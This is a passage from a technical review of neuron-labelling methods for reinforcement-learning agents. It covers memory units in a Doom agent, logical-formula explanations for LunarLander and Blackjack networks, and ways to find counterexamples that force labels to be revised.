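Steps 60 to 99 are the most informative. A unit that stays negative during these steps is recording that the agent has seen the red armour, while one that returns to zero was responding to the armour in view. If the unit never leaves zero before step 100, the label "has seen the green armour" still fits and the three-value reading is wrong. Episode B may already contain the answer, because the agent started with no armour in view and presumably came across some later, but Jaunet and colleagues describe only the start of that episode.

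The published descriptions of the unit also disagree. In the text, it is blue until the green armour comes into view and orange from then on. According to the summary figure's caption, it is blue when the agent sees the red armour before the green, and then orange until the agent sees the green armour. The caption's version also appears on the project's web page and in Jaunet's thesis, where the figure includes the words "Gathering armor", apparently for this unit. Episode C supports the text, since the green armour was in view from the start and the unit was orange throughout. The caption's "until" is probably a slip for "after". But the first half of the caption's description links the blue value to the red armour, which the text never does explicitly, and this link is part of the three-value reading. A plot of the unit's values with the first sighting of each armour marked would have removed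 the ambiguity.

### Units for a gathered health pack

Expert 1 selected the last part of an episode, from one step after the agent picked up the health pack to the moment it picked up the soul-sphere. He sorted the units by how much they changed and found two with similar activity. Both were blue throughout this interval and grey for most of the rest of the episode. He called them flags and suggested they signalled that the agent had the health pack and should now look for the soul-sphere.

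On closer inspection, he noticed that both units had become active four steps, or 16 game frames, before the agent gathered the pack. That gap is too long to be a one-step error in the log. The units could not have been recording a pickup that hadn't happened yet, so the label "has gathered the health pack" is too narrow. A score averaged over steps could easily hide this. If the agent took 100 steps to find the soul-sphere after gathering the pack, the label would be right on 100 of the 104 steps on which the units were active, or 96%, but wrong about when they switched on.

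The label "about to gather the health pack" fits the four early steps but not the long period afterwards. The units might instead switch on when the agent gets close to the pack and stay on whether or not it picks the pack up. Normal play rarely separates the approach from the pick-up, because the agent nearly always completes it. A researcher could separate them by letting the agent approach until the units change, then deleting the pack from the simulator before contact. The units don't record the pick-up if they stay blue, but they at least depend on it taking place if they return to grey. If the agent then went to collect the soul-sphere without having the health pack, it would be acting as if the pick-up had happened.

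This test would not separate "has gathered the health pack" from "should look for the soul-sphere", because the rules of the game make both true at the same time. Separating them requires a modified game in which a wrong pick-up doesn't end the episode, so that the researcher can steer the agent over the health pack before it has any armour. If the first label is right, the units should switch on, and if the second is right, they should stay off. But the agent never played on after a wrong pick-up in training, so its memory might behave unusually.

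Seeing two units change together is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the description covers only one episode, and a few of the 128 units could change near the pick-up by chance. If the same two units changed at the pick-up in a second episode, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### A unit for a health pack seen

Expert 2 found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had gathered both the red armour and the health pack. The red armour comes first, so the unit switched off when the agent gathered the health pack. Expert 2 labelled the unit a flag for whether the agent had seen the health pack, because it was active whatever the agent had gathered so far.

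That label is too broad to fit his own episode. Once the agent has seen the health pack, "has seen the health pack" remains true for the rest of the episode, but the unit switched off. "Has seen the health pack and has not gathered it yet" fits the whole description and is more useful to the agent, since it marks a pack the agent has yet to collect. The figure in Jaunet's thesis nevertheless has the label "Flag for seeing health pack".

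The unit might also mean that the agent knows where to find the pack. Gathering the pack would then switch the unit off because nothing would be left to find. To test this, a researcher could delete the pack after the agent has seen it and moved on, then let the agent return to the spot. The unit should stay on if it means "seen and not gathered", but switch off when the agent finds the spot empty if it means "knows where the pack is".

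### Claims about what the agent does not remember

The experts agreed that the agent pursues one item at a time, and that it stores which items it has gathered but not the positions of every item it has seen. If so, the agent plays without the spatial memory that Beeching and colleagues meant the task to require. But the armour unit and Expert 2's health-pack unit both changed when an item came into view, before the agent had gathered it. The two units therefore seem to carry information beyond which items the agent has gathered, though not necessarily the items' positions.

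Part of the evidence for the experts' conclusion came from the soul-sphere. In one episode, it was in view before the agent had gathered the red armour. The saliency map did not highlight it, and Expert 2 saw no change in the memory. Near the end, when the agent had the other three items and met the soul-sphere again, the saliency map highlighted it and the memory changed. Expert 2 first thought that the agent hadn't perceived the sphere the first time, then concluded that the agent had ignored it intentionally. Replay cannot show which explanation is right, because the sphere may have been further away or at a different angle the first time. A better test would show the agent the same image of the sphere twice, once with the hidden state from before the red armour and once with the hidden state from after the health pack. Any difference in the response would then come from the memory.

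Expert 1 similarly concluded that the agent's memory did not encode a dead end. He had seen the agent turn right for almost 15 steps to get out of it, and later found that the agent had been in the same dead end twice. But the agent may have had a trace of the earlier visit and not used it, and no single replay can exclude that. A researcher could train a classifier to tell from the hidden state whether the agent has been at its current position before, and test it on mazes it wasn't trained on. If it did no better than a classifier given only the current image and the number of steps so far, that would support Expert 1's conclusion.

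### Testing the labels outside the tool

Jaunet and colleagues present these labels only as hypotheses. In *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaunet states that once experts have used DRLViz to form a hypothesis about the memory, they need external tools to "confirm or deny" it. The same group's masking tool sets chosen units to zero, which tests how the agent behaves without them but not when they are active.

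The armour unit would be easy to test with the existing recordings. Expert 3 used at least three of the 20 episodes, so at most 17 remain for the test. A short script could find the first sighting of each armour in the log and read the unit's value before and after it. Because the experts judged the values by colour, the researcher should set the boundaries between negative, near zero and positive in advance, for example at −0.3 and 0.3. Only episodes in which the red armour appears first can test the claim about negative values. If either armour is equally likely to appear first, that would be eight or nine of the 17. The researcher can enlarge the sample by recording more episodes and loading them into DRLViz, which requires changing the name of the data file in its code.

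## Fitting logical formulas to units automatically

The DRLViz experts compared one label at a time with the episodes they replayed, but a program can compare thousands if researchers give it a list of yes/no concepts and a score to maximise. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) did this for image networks, scoring each unit by how well the regions where the unit was most active overlapped with regions that people had labelled with a concept such as "lamp". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the search from single concepts to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

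*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) applies the formula search to two agents. One lands a small spacecraft in the game LunarLander, and the other plays Blackjack. Both are deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the future reward for each action and choose the one with the highest estimate. Neither agent has a memory, so the units are neurons in an ordinary layer, the last one before the action estimates.

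### Turning numbers into concepts

A LunarLander state consists of eight numbers: horizontal position x, height y, two velocities, angle, angular velocity and two sensors that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The search needs yes/no concepts such as "height below 0.52". In the paper's first version, Jiang and colleagues chose the intervals by hand. In the revised version, they cut each variable where the agent's value estimate V changes most, taking V as the highest of the action estimates in a state. For a possible cut at τ, they calculate the variance reduction:

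VR(τ) = Var(V) − [(n_L / n) × Var_L(V) + (n_R / n) × Var_R(V)]

Here n is the number of recorded states, n_L is the number at or below τ, and n_R is the number above it. Var_L and Var_R are the variances of V within those two groups. The best cut leaves the value estimates on each side as uniform as possible.

Suppose four states have heights 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2, and values 100, 90, 20 and 10. The variance of the values is 1,625. A cut between 0.4 and 1.0 leaves a variance of 25 on each side, a reduction of 1,600. A cut between 0.2 and 0.4 separates one state from the other three, which have a variance of about 1,267, so the reduction is only 675. The algorithm makes the first cut, then divides the resulting intervals in the same way.

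Jiang and colleagues chose the number of intervals by replacing each state's value with the average for its interval and measuring the squared error. The error fell quickly up to four intervals and slowly after that, so they used four for every continuous variable. For height, the cuts are at 0.52, 0.91 and 1.37, which gives the concepts Y1 (lowest) to Y4 (highest).

These cuts depend on the agent's value estimate, not on the neuron, so they may miss the point where a neuron switches. The cuts for x are at −0.02, 0.12 and 0.23, but x can go down to −1.5, so no formula can distinguish a lander slightly left of centre from one far to the left. Cutting each variable separately can also hide the effects of combinations of variables. If tilting is good on one side of the landing pad and bad on the other, the average value may hardly change with the tilt.

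### Searching for the best formula

The method counts a neuron as active when its activation is above zero. It scores a formula by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula is true divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

Trying every formula would take too long, so the method uses beam search, which keeps a shortlist of formulas. The first shortlist contains all the single concepts. In each round, the algorithm joins every formula on the shortlist to each single concept with AND or OR, and also negates the shortlisted formulas. It scores the results and keeps the best few for the next round.

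Eight invented states show how this works:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Left | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leg touching | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Neuron active | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

"Low" scores 3/4 = 0.75, because it is true in all three active states and one inactive state. "Left" scores 2/5 = 0.40 and "leg touching" scores 1/3 = 0.33. Among the pairs, "low AND left" scores 2/3 = 0.67 and "left OR leg touching" scores 3/5 = 0.60, so no pair improves on "low". In the next round, "(low AND left) OR leg touching" scores 1. A search that kept only the best formula would have discarded "low AND left" and missed this one, but keeping a shortlist of two different formulas is enough to find it.

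Jiang and colleagues used a shortlist of ten and allowed up to five concepts per formula. Their networks had three layers of 64 neurons, and they analysed only neurons that were active in at least 5% of states. With 26 LunarLander concepts, the search scores roughly 3,000 formulas per neuron, out of about 650 million if different orders of the same concepts count separately, so it can easily miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula and used it to check labels for image networks. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the beam-search labels were not the best available. LunarLander concepts overlap all the time, since every state has a height, a speed and an angle.

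### The LunarLander labels

Jiang and colleagues describe three LunarLander neurons in detail. In the formulas, X, Y, Vx and ω stand for horizontal position, height, horizontal velocity and angular velocity, and each number refers to an interval, counting from the lowest.

| Neuron | Formula | Jaccard similarity | Published description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | left leg touching AND right leg touching | 0.984 | Ground contact |
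| 41 | ((ω1 OR Vx3) AND NOT right leg touching) OR Vx4 OR Y4 | 0.999 | High altitude or high horizontal speed |
| 9 | (left leg touching OR X1) AND NOT Y4 | 0.840 | Low altitude on the left |

Neuron 19 has the most convincing label. Its formula is short and is true only when the lander is on the ground, which makes a high score hard to get by accident. The neuron might still respond to something else that accompanies landing, such as lack of movement.

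Neuron 41 has a higher score but a doubtful description. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a monitor of "high-energy" states, but Vx3 covers horizontal velocities from −0.34 to 0.48, which includes zero. A lander that hovers motionless just above the ground therefore satisfies the formula. When the right leg is in the air, the formula is false only if the lander is no higher than 1.37, is moving left at 0.34 or faster and has a positive angular velocity. The simpler description "right leg off the ground" might be nearly as accurate, but Jiang and colleagues give no score for it.

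The meaning of Y4 is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues treat it as height above 0.91 in the text but above 1.37 in their table of thresholds. The lander starts at a height of about 1.4, so Y4 covers about the top third of the descent under the text's threshold, but little more than the first moments under the table's. If the table is right, neuron 9's label is true on the left at almost any height, so "low altitude" is the wrong description. "Left" also needs care, because Jiang and colleagues call X1 the "far-left region" although it begins at −0.02, practically the centre.

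### The Blackjack labels

In Blackjack, the player either takes another card ("hit") or stops ("stick"), and tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Each concept is a specific value of the player's sum, a specific value of the dealer's visible card, or whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The last two columns give each neuron's weights in the estimates for the two actions.

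| Neuron | Label | Jaccard similarity | Stick | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sum is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 13 | Sum is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.81 | −0.35 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 6 | Sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| 60 | no usable ace AND 20 OR 21 AND dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.27 |

The agent's choice depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so a neuron with two negative weights can still favour an action. Neuron 13 lowers the estimate for sticking more than it lowers the estimate for hitting, so it favours hitting on a low sum, as a good player would.

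Neuron 60 has the lowest score, and its published interpretation conflicts with the rules of the game. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it lowers the value estimates in "almost-lost situations". But a player who sticks on 21 cannot lose, and one who sticks on 20 loses only if the dealer reaches 21. A simpler explanation for the weights is that the neuron discourages hitting on a hand that another card would probably ruin. The formula also lacks brackets, so it is unclear whether the dealer's 10 matters when the player has 20.

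### High scores without much information

A neuron that is active in 90% of states scores 0.9 with the label "always", which gives no information about when the neuron is active. The search can produce such a label, for example "X1 OR X2 OR X3 OR X4". The 5% rule excludes rarely active neurons, but Jiang and colleagues set no upper limit and don't report how often each neuron was active.

Without that number, the score of 0.999 for neuron 41 is impossible to interpret. If the neuron was active in 9,990 of the 10,000 states, "always" would score just as well. If it was active in 9,500, the formula made only about ten errors and was right about nearly all the inactive states. A second Jaccard score for the inactive states would distinguish these cases, because it would be 0 for "always" and about 0.98 for the formula in the second case.

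The label for neuron 6 has a similar problem. With cards drawn at random, about 88% of opening hands have a sum other than 9, 10 or 11. A neuron active on every opening hand would thus score 0.88 with this label, and the published score is 0.89. Neuron 6 is probably not active on every hand, because the search would then have found a better formula, but the score is still weak evidence for the label.

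Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, give the score to expect by chance. If a neuron is active in a share p of states and an unrelated label is true in a share q, the expected Jaccard similarity is

pq / (p + q − pq)

The expected score is 0.82 when both shares are 90% and 0.05 when both are 10%. Chung and colleagues subtract the expected score from the observed one, which gives "always" a score of exactly 0. Their significance test assumes independent observations, so shuffling whole episodes is safer for an agent, as long as the researcher repeats the entire formula search on each shuffled recording.

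Another remedy is to prohibit very broad labels. The search method in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) by default accepts only formulas that are true of at most half the inputs, and it ranks them by AUC instead of Jaccard similarity.

Base rates also explain why these scores are so much higher than those for image networks. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a concept detector if its score exceeded 0.04, and Mu and Andreas found an average score of 0.059 for single concepts. In both studies, a unit counted as active only in the top 0.5% of positions, so a broad label scored close to zero. The higher scores for agents therefore don't show that their neurons are easier to understand.

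### Formulas that absorb exceptions

Adding "OR" and another concept lets a formula cover states that it had missed. Raising the maximum length cannot lower the best possible score, because every shorter formula remains available. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise scores artificially. They also ran their search on untrained networks and got labels that joined common concepts, typically colours, with OR. The same check could be run on an untrained LunarLander agent.

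Longer formulas are sometimes informative. Mu and Andreas found an image unit whose best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. When they allowed ten concepts, the formula covered various sports fields but excluded football fields, and the score rose to 0.17. In another case, the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to stand for vertical rails, a concept missing from their list. The ORs in neuron 41's formula might similarly stand for one missing concept. For example, a neuron that responds to a weighted sum of height and speed has a diagonal boundary, which combinations of height and speed intervals can only approximate in steps.

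One test is whether the formula still works on new states. Jiang and colleagues derived the concepts from 100,000 transitions and fitted the formulas to a separate set of 10,000 states, but they report no scores on states that the formula search had not used. If the 10,000 states were independent, choosing among 3,000 formulas would inflate the scores only slightly. But if they came from complete landings of about 300 steps each, the sample contains only about 33 landings, and a formula could fit details specific to those landings.

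### Lower scores in wider networks

The average score also depends on network size. Jiang and colleagues found that it fell steadily as they widened the layers, although every network solved the task, and that networks with three layers scored highest. They chose the network with 64 neurons per layer partly for this reason, so the published labels may be better than those for a typical agent. They suggest that wider networks spread learned information over more neurons. Alternatively, neurons in wide layers may be active less often, which would lower the score of any broad label even if the neurons were equally easy to describe.

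Bau and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in an image network. When they widened one layer from 256 to 768 units, many more units matched a concept, and the matching units covered more concepts. But they counted good matches, while Jiang and colleagues averaged over all the neurons they analysed. A wide layer can contain more good matches and still have a lower average.

### Moving the lander and changing a card

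To check whether the labels explain behaviour, Jiang and colleagues changed a state so that a label became false. LunarLander neuron 5 contributes most to firing the left engine, and its formula depends mainly on X4, which is true when x is above 0.23. They moved the lander from x = 0.27 to x = −0.24 and kept everything else the same. The neuron's activation fell from 4.00 to −4.48 (measured before the network replaces negative values with zero), and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine.

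They did the same for three Blackjack neurons:

| Neuron | Change | Activation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player's sum from 20 to 14 | 2.04 to −1.03 | Stick to hit |
| 13 | Player's sum from 6 to 17 | 2.04 to −6.89 | Hit to stick |
| 17 | Dealer's card from 9 to 5 | 1.07 to −0.92 | Hit to stick |

Jiang and colleagues call this causal validation, but they changed the input rather than the neuron, and the new input reaches every other neuron too. Any competent Blackjack agent sticks on 20 and hits on 14, so the action would switch even if neuron 28 had no influence on it. As a rough estimate from the published weights, the neuron adds 2.04 × (0.37 − 0.16), or about 0.43, to the advantage of sticking over hitting on the hand with 20. Removing it would change the action only if the total advantage was smaller than that, and Jiang and colleagues don't report the total. Mu and Andreas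 warn against treating such labels as causal proof.

Each test is also a single case with a large change, so many labels are consistent with the result. For neuron 28, comparing sums of 16 and 17 would test the edge of the label, which matters because the published text describes the range as starting above 17 while the formula includes 17. The problem is clearer for neuron 5, where the paper's first version reports the same test and activations with a different formula. At x = 0.1 in this state, the first formula remains true, but the main term of the revised formula is false. Both labels passed the published test, and moving the lander to x = 0.1 could have distinguished them.

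### Concepts about the past

All of these concepts describe the current state, which is enough for agents without memory but not for flag units. If a flag unit stays active for 300 steps but the item was in view for only the first 30, "item in view" scores just 0.10. If "item has been in view" isn't on the list, the search will use current-state concepts instead. For an agent that sees a key in one room and then spends the episode in two others, "second room OR third room" could score highly. That label would be wrong, because the unit records that the agent has seen the key, not where the agent is.

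Researchers could add a concept of the form "has happened in this episode" for each event in the log. The health-pack unit that Expert 2 found would then fit "has seen the health pack AND NOT has gathered the health pack". Events that can recur need concepts of the form "A has happened since B". Twenty events give 380 of these, and such a long list makes chance matches more likely.

A single threshold at zero would also be unsuitable for the armour unit in the Doom agent, which seemed to have three levels. La Rosa and colleagues avoid using a single threshold in image networks by dividing each unit's activations into several ranges and searching for a separate formula for each range. If the armour unit does have three levels, this search should find a different formula for each, such as "has seen the red armour AND NOT has seen the green armour" for negative values.

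## Searching for counterexamples and revising the label

The DRLViz experts and the formula search both fitted their labels to episodes that an agent happened to produce. A label can fit all of those episodes and still be wrong. The next task is to look for counterexamples (steps or episodes where the unit doesn't do what its label predicts) and revise the label accordingly.

### Why labels from the strongest activations are too broad

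Researchers can label a unit quickly by collecting the steps on which it is most active and writing down what those steps have in common. This leaves out the steps on which the unit is inactive, so they can miss that a label is too broad. Suppose a unit is active only when a key is in view and within reach. In one recording, a key is in view on 400 steps and within reach on 50 of them. A key is in view on all ten of the steps with the strongest activations, so the researcher writes "key in view". That label is wrong on the 350 steps where the key is out of reach, and the researcher doesn't see those steps because the unit is inactive on them.

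In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label GPT-2's neurons from the texts that activated them most. The paper's contributions list credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from another language model, Qwen3-4b. It tests labels for features, the outputs of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, with few of them active at once. One feature's existing label was negative contractions with "n't", but "won't" and "don't" did not activate it in tests, and the label that survived was "can't". More examples of "can't" would never have contradicted the broad label, because every "can't" contains "n't".

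Labelling a unit from its top ten activations can also make the label too narrow, because the unit may respond weakly to things that never reach the top ten. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) cite studies showing that labels based only on the highest activations are fragile and easy to manipulate. They describe the whole range of activations instead.

### Why waiting for exceptions finds few

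Recording more normal play is an inefficient way to find counterexamples. Suppose a well-trained agent sees the key but does not take it in one episode out of 200. A set of 20 episodes has about a 10% chance of including such a case, and 598 episodes are needed for a 95% chance.

Some counterexamples to a label never occur in a recording, however long it is. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied robot controllers and found that every feature combines an object with its place in the training scenes. Changing a feature therefore cannot show whether it stands for the object or the place, so the researcher has to move the object to find out.

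### Sources of counterexamples, from cheap to expensive

Episodes set aside before labelling are the easiest source of counterexamples because they already exist. The most useful steps are those where the label applies but the unit is least active, and those where the label doesn't apply but the unit is most active. Taking only one or two of these steps from each episode helps, since neighbouring steps repeat the same case.

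Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, made this check systematic for controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the main simulated test, they chose labels using 12 of 20 starting positions on nine tasks, then tested them on the other eight positions and on a tenth task. They kept a label only if it was true at least 90% of the time its feature was active. The feature also had to be active often enough and in several episodes, with no single episode accounting for too much of the activity. Many sparse-autoencoder features of the controller OpenVLA passed, but none of its ordinary neurons did.

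Finding rare events takes more computing but little storage. A script can run thousands of new episodes, check the ground-truth variables at every step and save only the episodes with an unusual combination, such as the agent seeing a key but not picking it up within 100 steps. If this happens in one episode in 200, finding ten cases takes about 2,000 episodes. Saving all of them would take 60 gigabytes at the Doom study's 30 megabytes per episode, while saving only the ten would take 0.3 gigabytes.

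The researcher has to know which combinations to ask for. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, find events without specifying them in advance. They mark the points needed to approximate a robot arm's path with straight lines, then group the marked moments by image, robot state and progress through the task. This method can miss counterexamples because it discards any group that appears in fewer than half of a task's episodes and doesn't detect events that leave the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

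Levels of a new kind can break correlations that hold throughout training, for example by putting the key in a room that never contained one. But the agent itself may fail in these levels. Grant and colleagues note that controllers with success rates above 90% fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. If a label fails in such a level, the cause may be the agent's inability to handle the level rather than an error in the label.

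Failed attempts are worth examining because they can help separate labels that would be hard to tell apart in successful ones. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that features labelled as holding a lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped the lid. The label "holding the lid" is therefore too narrow, and "about to hold the lid" is a possible replacement.

Contrast episodes take the most work to design. The simulator changes one thing and keeps everything else the same, so that two labels lead to opposite predictions. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, built a whole task this way. Their agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, which never assign a shape to the same bucket. It can learn which rule applies only from whether the game accepts or rejects its moves. One feature is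 active early in episodes when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1, which is correct under the second rule. These moves fail about half the time, so the feature is active before the agent can know the rule, and "trying the second rule" is a better label than "knows that the second rule applies". Both labels would have fitted recordings made only under the second rule.

Another feature that Tan and colleagues describe is active when the agent correctly puts a square into bucket 2. It could represent that move, or the agent having worked out that the first rule applies. They base their description on the feature's 64 strongest activations, which can't be used to distinguish between the two. A better test is to check later moves with circles under the same rule. The feature should be active there if it represents the rule, but not if it represents the move.

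### Two runs that separate four labels

Suppose a unit in the maze agent switches on at some point in most successful episodes. Four labels seem plausible: "key seen" (at any time in the episode), "key held", "near the door" and "late in the episode". They are hard to tell apart in normal play, because a good agent sees the key, takes it and reaches the door near the end of the episode.

Two runs are enough to tell these four apart. For run A, the researcher builds a level in which the agent starts beside the locked door and explores. At step 100 it sees the key through a barred window. It finds the way round, picks up the key at step 200, reaches the door at step 300, and opens it at step 319, which ends the run. For run B, the simulator removes the key and replays the actions from run A, so the agent is in the same place at every step.

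| Label | Run A: key present | Run B: key removed, same actions |
|---|---|---|
| Key seen | On from step 100 | Off throughout |
| Key held | On from step 200 | Off throughout |
| Near the door | On at the start, off while away, on from step 300 | The same as run A |
| Late in the episode | Off at first, on from some step to the end | On from the same step as in run A |

If the unit switched on at step 100 in run A, it could be recording the key or counting steps, so run B is also needed. In run B, a unit that counts steps would still switch on at step 100, while a unit that records the key would stay off.

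Reading the unit at every step also reveals labels that weren't on the list. A unit that is on only from step 100 to 199 of run A fits "key seen and not yet held", and one that is on only from step 300 onward fits "at the door with the key".

The researcher then uses the result to choose which run to add. If the unit switched on at about step 200, it might respond to the key being within reach, and deleting the key at step 199 would test that. If it switched on at step 100, it might respond to any small, bright object. To test that, the researcher can replace the key with a coin and replay the actions again.

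If the simulator and the network are both deterministic, the hidden states in runs A and B are identical until the first image that differs. Any later difference must come from the key. But removing anything from an image may disturb many units a little, and in run B the agent follows a route it had no reason to choose. As a control, the researcher can remove a lamp instead of the key. If the unit changes as much without the lamp as without the key, it isn't specific to keys. The pair also contains only one sighting, so the researcher should repeat the comparison in several layouts with the events at different steps.

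### Labels that depend on the dataset

The choice of levels can determine which label a researcher chooses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an older language model. They read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a consistent label and had no reason to doubt it.

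Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Annotators found patterns just as often for random mixtures of neurons as for single neurons, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a particular neuron is meaningful to label.

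"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" argues that each dataset occupies its own region of the network's activation space, and that sentences close together in a region tend to be similar. The ten sentences that activate a unit most in any dataset will therefore often share something. This problem is probably worse in an agent's recording, because the ten steps with the highest activation may all come from the same few seconds in the same room.

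Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs in a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. They recommend testing on several datasets. For an agent, the equivalent is to test a label on several kinds of level, and the label should name the kinds in which it held.

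### Automated loops for language and image models

Several groups have automated the search for counterexamples, but on language and image models, where a test case is just a text or a picture. In the earliest method covered here, by Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a label, the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them, and GPT-4 revised the label. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, this increased the labels' scores. Before revision, only a little over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label may fail on new kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

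Easy negative cases make a test easy to pass. In the Doom game, a randomly chosen inactive step will usually show an empty corridor, so any label that mentions an item will correctly predict that the unit is inactive. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for close negatives, which are sentences similar to those that activate the feature. These were more effective at contradicting labels. For example, Han and colleagues tested a feature that was active on programming code that locks shared data with the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed inactive, so the word "lock" was not enough to activate it.

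Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also replaced single-sentence labels with structured lists of components, so that they could change one part of a label at a time. They organized the search for a better label as a branching tree. Both changes improved the labels.

Han and colleagues start with four candidate labels, drawn from the ten texts that activate a feature most. For each label, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature. Depending on the result, the method accepts the label, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text. They compared the final labels with those in Neuronpedia, a public database of automatic labels, for ten features in each of 12 layers. When texts were written from the labels, the share that activated the feature rose in every layer, by 0.28 on average. The accuracy of predictions about new text rose by only 0.07 on average and did not rise in one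 layer. This difference makes sense because the method mostly tests labels with texts that should activate the feature, as the first measure does.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use more balanced tests, with 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. They rank the original label against the revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the reviser, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because the loop could produce up to four revisions per feature. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. It would be fairer to choose one revision in advance and test it against the original on new texts.

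The individual cases are more convincing. One original label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". It missed that the text was informal French, which all the revisions added.

The loop in Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, is for image networks and has three stages:

- Select: keep a neuron only if its activation on the top 1% of images is far above its median, and take its 20 strongest images.
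- Hypothesise: group the most active parts of those images and choose the two best-matching descriptions for each group from a fixed list.
- Verify: have an image generator draw pictures from each description, and measure how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

Ji and colleagues tested two candidate labels for a neuron in the network ResNet-18 by measuring how often matching pictures activated it above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary images pass. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" passed 98% of the time, and pictures of "small round beards" passed 26% of the time. They treat the second label as wrong, and their loop discards it. But pictures of small round beards passed 26 times as often as ordinary images, so the neuron may respond to something that beards and curly coats share. A loop that revised labels could look for that shared feature.

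On the larger network ResNet-50, labels that passed verification had an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Some improvement is guaranteed, because verification removes labels with below-average rates before averaging the rest. The average without verification was 73%, so verification accounts for nearly half of the gain. The test can show that a label is too broad but not that it is too narrow, so a neuron that responds to both curly coats and carpets would pass as "curly dense coat".

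Another way to test a label is to add a suspected cue to an input that otherwise shouldn't activate the unit. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that seem to represent reasoning but may instead respond to words that often accompany it. They inject such words into texts and also have a language model look for counterexamples. The equivalent in a game would be to paste a key-coloured patch into images that contain no key.

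### What exists for games and robots

No published procedure seems to revise the labels of units in a game or robot agent in response to counterexamples. Ahmed and colleagues come closest, but they keep or drop labels rather than rewrite them. Tan and colleagues score features on 10,000 held-out samples but don't go on to revise the labels. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests hypotheses automatically, but the agents are language models and the hypotheses concern their behaviour. Of the hypotheses drawn from single features, 45% proved understandable and useful for prediction. Grouping related features raised this to 90%, compared with 21% for hypotheses that a language model wrote from summaries.

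Jin and colleagues give two reasons why hidden units are harder to label and test in robot controllers than in text models. A robot controller outputs movement, so there are no output words to suggest a label, and checking a unit's effect takes complete, resource-intensive runs. Physical robots can also provide little data on failures. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames from failed attempts showed the failure.

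Computing power probably wouldn't limit this testing for a small game agent. If each label were tested on 24 episodes, matching the 24 texts Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used, one round in the Doom game would take at most 12,600 steps. Five rounds for each of 128 units would take about 8 million steps, or 4% of the 200 million observations on which Beeching and colleagues trained such agents.

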